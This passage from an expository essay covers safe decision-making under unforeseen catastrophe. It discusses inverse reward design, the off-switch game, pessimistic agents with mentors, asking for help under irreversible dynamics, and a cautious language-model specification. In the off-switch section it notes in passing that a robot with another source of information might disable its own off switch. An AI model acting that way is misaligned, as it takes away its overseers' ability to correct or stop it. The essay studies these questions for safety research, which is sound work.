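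Slack, reversible steps and limited exposure are less vulnerable to this objection than a separate defence against each imagined disaster, because one precaution covers many causes and doesn't need more resources as the list of disasters grows. But a precaution also adds a new part to the system, which can fail in its own way. For example, the program that ruined Knight Capital was part of the firm's testing platform.

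## Pessimism and asking for help in learning agents

Researchers have tried to design artificial agents that are cautious about dangers nobody listed in advance. Some assume the worst about whatever the evidence leaves open, some hand the decision to a person, and some do both. To make up for what the agent doesn't know, every design needs either a set of hypotheses that already includes the danger or someone else who can avoid it.

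### A terrain the designer forgot

Designers usually give an agent its goal as a reward function, which scores each outcome. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function a designer writes as evidence about what she wants. She wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it may be a poor guide in others.

In their example, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and she writes a reward function that achieves this on her test maps. But she forgot that the real maps also contain lava, which would destroy the robot.

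The robot considers many possible true reward functions. Each one is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature of the terrain, and the robot asks how well the designer's function $\tilde w$ would have served her on the test maps if $w$ were what she really wanted:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{k\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ counts the features that the robot meets on the test maps when it follows $\tilde w$, $k$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of her possible choices add up to 1. The test maps have no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the numerator nor the denominator, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

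Suppose a robot can take a short cut of five steps that crosses one square of lava, or go around in eight steps, and each step subtracts 1 point. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth +10, 0 or −10 points. The average is 0, so the short cut scores −5 and the way around scores −8, and the robot drives into the lava.

Considering many reward functions doesn't help here. The total reward is a weighted sum, so, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, averaging over the possible reward functions is the same as planning on their mean. An expected-cost planner and a certainty-equivalent planner therefore make the same choice. Both would go around if the possible values were +10, 0 and −100, because the mean would be −30. Averaging fails when the robot's initial beliefs understate how bad unfamiliar terrain could be.

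Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of reward functions from the robot's beliefs and plan for the worst case in that set. The short cut could score −15, so the robot goes around.

One problem with this kind of caution is that rewards have no natural zero, so the worst case depends on where the designer sets it. Suppose path A is either 100 points better than path B or 1 point worse. If B is set to zero, the worst case for A is −1, so the robot picks B. If A is set to zero, the worst case for B is −100, so the robot picks A. In preliminary tests, the best reference point for zero was the average of the features on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps.

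In the main experiment, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. A robot that followed the designer's reward as written drove into lava more often than one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning. This was also true in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

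The experiment is nearly a decade old and used small grids, where the robot could solve the planning problem exactly, but its main limitations are still relevant. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The robot also has a reason to avoid lava only if some reward function in its set penalises lava. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would match what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to progress, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extended their method in that direction.

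### The off switch

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants can also let her decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when the robot has a reason to do so. The robot can act at once and bypass the owner, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose a delivery robot could cut across its owner's field. The robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she doesn't mind, in which case the short cut is worth 10 dollars to her. Otherwise she has just sown the field and would lose 50 dollars. If $U$ is the value of the short cut to her, acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]=4$ dollars on average and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, an owner who never makes mistakes will allow the short cut only when it benefits her:

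$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]=0.9\times10=9$$

Waiting is worth 5 dollars more than the next best option. This difference is again the value of information, and here the information is the owner's decision.

If we replace $U$ with its mean, the robot becomes certain that the short cut is worth 4 dollars. If the owner never makes mistakes, she will allow it, and waiting is worth the same as acting. But if she makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, the robot expects only 3.80 dollars from waiting, so it acts without asking her. The robot that kept its uncertainty would still wait, because waiting is worth 8.30 dollars even with her mistakes.

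Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2 R-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

The quantity $R$ measures how strongly the owner's decision depends on what is good for her. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Replacing $U$ with its mean sets $\sigma^2$ to zero. This removes the first term, which is the whole benefit of deferring, and leaves only the loss from unwanted corrections.

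However, a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies keeps asking for help and accomplishes less, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. A robot also shouldn't always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They also note that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

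The model's most serious difficulty with rare disasters is its assumption that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. A person may fail to recognise a disaster because it is rare and unfamiliar. Suppose the short cut has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing 50,000 dollars, and the owner still wrongly forbids 5 per cent of harmless trips. If she misses 5 per cent of the disasters, waiting for her decision is worth about 7 dollars. If she misses 20 per cent, waiting has negative value and the robot should stay off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, though someone still has to estimate them.

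### The worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is unsure how the world works, unlike the robot in inverse reward design, which knows this but is unsure of its goal. The agent starts with a countable set of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards for any sequence of actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it lists the models from most to least probable, stopping once their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case average reward across the listed models.

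For the truck at the bridge, suppose the agent has three models and the detour costs 40 dollars in all of them.

| Model | Probability | Average cost of crossing (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge never collapses | 0.97 | 10 |
| It collapses once in 1,000 crossings | 0.02 | 110 |
| It collapses once in 10 crossings | 0.01 | 10,010 |

With $\beta=0.98$, the list contains the first two models. The worse of them predicts that crossing will cost 110 dollars, so the truck takes the detour. With $\beta=0.95$, the list contains only the first model, and the pessimistic agent crosses. The average cost over all three models is 112 dollars, so an expected-cost planner would be more cautious than the pessimistic agent. Like chance constraints, the threshold ignores improbable outcomes however terrible they are, because it drops the models that predict them.

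Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide when its own worst-case value is zero, or when following the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it asking the mentor to decide falls to zero.

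Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The chance that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent first gives to the true model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The constant $c_E$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can count against one and not the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays on the list, and every plan that leads straight to $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan, or calls the mentor if it has none.

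Nobody has to describe the disaster to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens. That is a remarkable guarantee, but it needs strong assumptions:

- The true model must be in the agent's set.
- For each event the theorem covers, the set must also contain the model that predicts zero reward afterwards. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory.
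- The true rewards must always stay above some positive minimum, so that zero is worse than anything the agent really experiences.
- The mentor's policy must be in the agent's set of mentor models, and the mentor must avoid the disaster, since the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does.

The last requirement is milder than it sounds, because the mentor only has to act safely, whereas the human in the off-switch game has to recognise a bad plan. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor might not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to take those actions by accident.

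Choosing $\beta$ is harder. The denominator $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$. If that is one in a million, the designer needs a $\beta$ of at least 99.999999 per cent to be 99 per cent sure that the agent won't cause the event. But the designer can't calculate the probability of $\mu_E$ for a disaster nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise the probability of the true model. The mentor's actions can't change $c_E$, though, because the two models agree about everything before the disaster.

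The method is also far too slow to run except with very simple sets of models, and the long-run results don't show how soon the agent catches up with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which an extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the world models and ask when an agent can safely copy what a mentor did before. Their agent faces $T$ situations in turn, and in each it either chooses an action or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability.

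A small average error, the usual aim in learning theory, doesn't ensure that an agent avoids catastrophe. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each step has a tiny average error, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of surviving all $T$ steps. They define the agent's *regret* as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of situations.

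To learn from past answers, the agent needs similar situations to call for similar actions. Let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $s(x,a)$ the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. Plaut and colleagues assume that, for some constant $L$ and every other situation $x'$,

$$|s(x,m(x))-s(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

*Local generalisation* requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation be almost as safe as taking the mentor's action in the present one.

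This condition can hold even for a bridge that fails when the water passes 5 metres, provided the mentor leaves a safety margin. Suppose the mentor goes around whenever the water is above 4 metres. Copying "cross" is then fatal only if the agent copies it from a situation more than a metre away, so the condition holds with $L=1$ per metre. If the mentor instead crosses at 4.99 metres and goes around at 5.01, copying the first action in the second situation is fatal, although the two are only 2 centimetres apart. A mentor who leaves a wider margin is therefore easier to learn from.

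Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation alone does not let an agent reliably avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. If the agent asks in a vanishing share of situations, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, which means catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small patches, each with its own safe action, so the agent cannot use an answer in one patch to infer the safe action in another. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but the agent makes so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain.

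The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known set of rules that is simple enough to learn. One such set is the rules of the form "cross if the water is below some level", provided that the water levels don't cluster too tightly. The agent keeps a weight for every rule, lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a rule drawn at random according to the weights. It asks for help occasionally at random, and also whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action that the agent is considering. The weighting keeps mistakes infrequent, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

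If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Both the regret and the share of situations with a question approach zero, but much more slowly when $n$ is large. The table shows the powers of $T$ for a million situations, without constants or logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Share of situations with a question |
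|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten numbers, the agent would need about $10^{42}$ situations before this estimate of the share fell to 10 per cent. These are upper bounds, so an agent may do much better in practice, but they guarantee little for an agent whose input is camera images.

### When there is no second attempt

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also require the agent to earn reward, in a world where its actions have lasting effects and there is no reset after a mistake.

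Plaut and colleagues use a simple example to explain why an agent needs some help. The agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell beforehand which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result in this case. Most earlier guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Others compare the agent with a good policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has already caused irreparable damage can still count as successful. Plaut and colleagues put Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee in this second group, although Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem is a separate result.

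The 2025 paper starts the agent and the mentor from the same state and lets each follow its own path. If the agent has a probability $p$ of ruining everything early on, it loses about $pT$ in reward, so its total regret can grow more slowly than $T$ only if $p$ approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can keep regret this low while asking fewer and fewer questions, even with infinitely many possible states. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited, unfamiliar environment with irreversible errors.

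The proof builds on the earlier method. It shows that any method that reliably avoids catastrophe across the whole class of problems must also earn high reward, because it has to stay close to what the mentor does. The regret grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, so high dimensionality is again a serious obstacle. If one number describes each situation, the average loss per step shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, but if it takes ten, the loss shrinks only as $T^{-1/22}$.

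Both papers measure the agent against its mentor. If the mentor would eventually drive onto a failing bridge, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better not to use the agent at all without a mentor who is almost always safe. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which is reasonable when a surgeon supervises a machine but less so when software makes thousands of decisions a second.

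### Surprises in an unchanging world

Agents using these methods ask for help when a situation looks new, but a disaster can also come from a familiar situation that the agent has misread. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that rare disasters can surprise an agent even in an unchanging environment, because the agent misperceives how likely and how harmful they are. They define such a disaster as a state and action that has a small probability of occurring but that the agent perceives as impossible, and whose harm the agent greatly underestimates. In the terms used here, such a disaster is a misjudged outcome, but it behaves like a missing one because the agent perceives its probability as zero.

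Their main theorem separates two kinds of error. The first shrinks as the agent gathers more data, because its estimates converge on the world as it perceives it. The second is the gap between that perceived world and the real one. More experience doesn't close this gap unless somebody also corrects the agent's perception, because the new data pass through the same distortion. The gap can be larger when the distortion is stronger and the disasters are less rare.

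Lee and colleagues also claim that misperception doesn't change the best decision when there is only one step. They reason that the distortion keeps rewards in the same order, so the best reward still looks best. This holds if each action has one fixed reward, but not if the reward depends on chance. At the bridge, an agent that perceives a one-in-a-thousand collapse as impossible makes the wrong choice in a single step.

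The paper takes the form of the distortion from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks, but this fits the hypothesis awkwardly. In the paper's insurance example, people pay 15 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars, although the average loss is only 10 dollars. Under the paper's assumptions about how people value losses, they would do this only if they treated the 1 per cent chance as more than 1.5 per cent. The hypothesis needs people to make the opposite error and round a small chance of loss down to nothing. People probably make both errors, depending on the case, but then the theory predicts little about a particular agent. It is also unclear why a machine would make either error unless it learned from human judgements.

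The real-world example is Lehman Brothers' 2008 bankruptcy. Lee and colleagues say that only investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours, while its capacity to absorb losses stayed the same. This is plausible, but a bank's survival depends partly on what investors think of it, so a change in their perception is also a change in the bank's environment.

An agent's behaviour may not reveal whether it misperceives anything. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows that an ordinary planner with correct probabilities and no special dislike of losses can become very cautious or very reckless near a state of permanent ruin. Suppose a trader with 1 dollar will lose a business worth 100 dollars unless she has 2 dollars by tonight. A bet that doubles her money one time in ten loses 80 cents on average, but she should take it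 because it is her only chance to keep the business. If she already had 2 dollars, she should refuse even a favourable bet that might leave her with 1. The paper's model has one dimension, two actions and known probabilities, so it shows only that such behaviour can be rational.

### Telling a language model to be careful

Developers of language models can also ask for caution in plain words. *SIGMA* (2026), on aligning language models with a written specification of their behaviour, includes an instruction to prefer cautious actions in situations that might be irreversible, and to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, because people can usually return to a missed opportunity but cannot undo a catastrophe. This risk-averse standard is stricter than minimising expected cost.

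Variance gives too little weight to a rare, large loss, as it did with the saver's precautionary premium. A harmless project that gains either nothing or 200 dollars, with equal probability, has a standard deviation of 100 dollars. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible 3,000-dollar loss has a standard deviation of about 95 dollars. An agent that looked only at variance would consider the first project riskier. The specification's separate emphasis on irreversible harm should prevent that mistake if the agent recognises the harm as irreversible.

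An agent that predicts a single outcome for each action can't follow the instruction, because every action appears to have zero variance. The specification states what its writers want, which is not evidence of how a model plans. To test how an agent plans, a researcher could tell it that a cheap option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss, then raise only the size of the loss, from 1,000 dollars to a million. An agent that weighs the outcomes should switch to the safe option at some point, while one that plans on the most likely outcome never will. The researcher would have to state the risk, since an agent that didn't know about it would also fail to switch.
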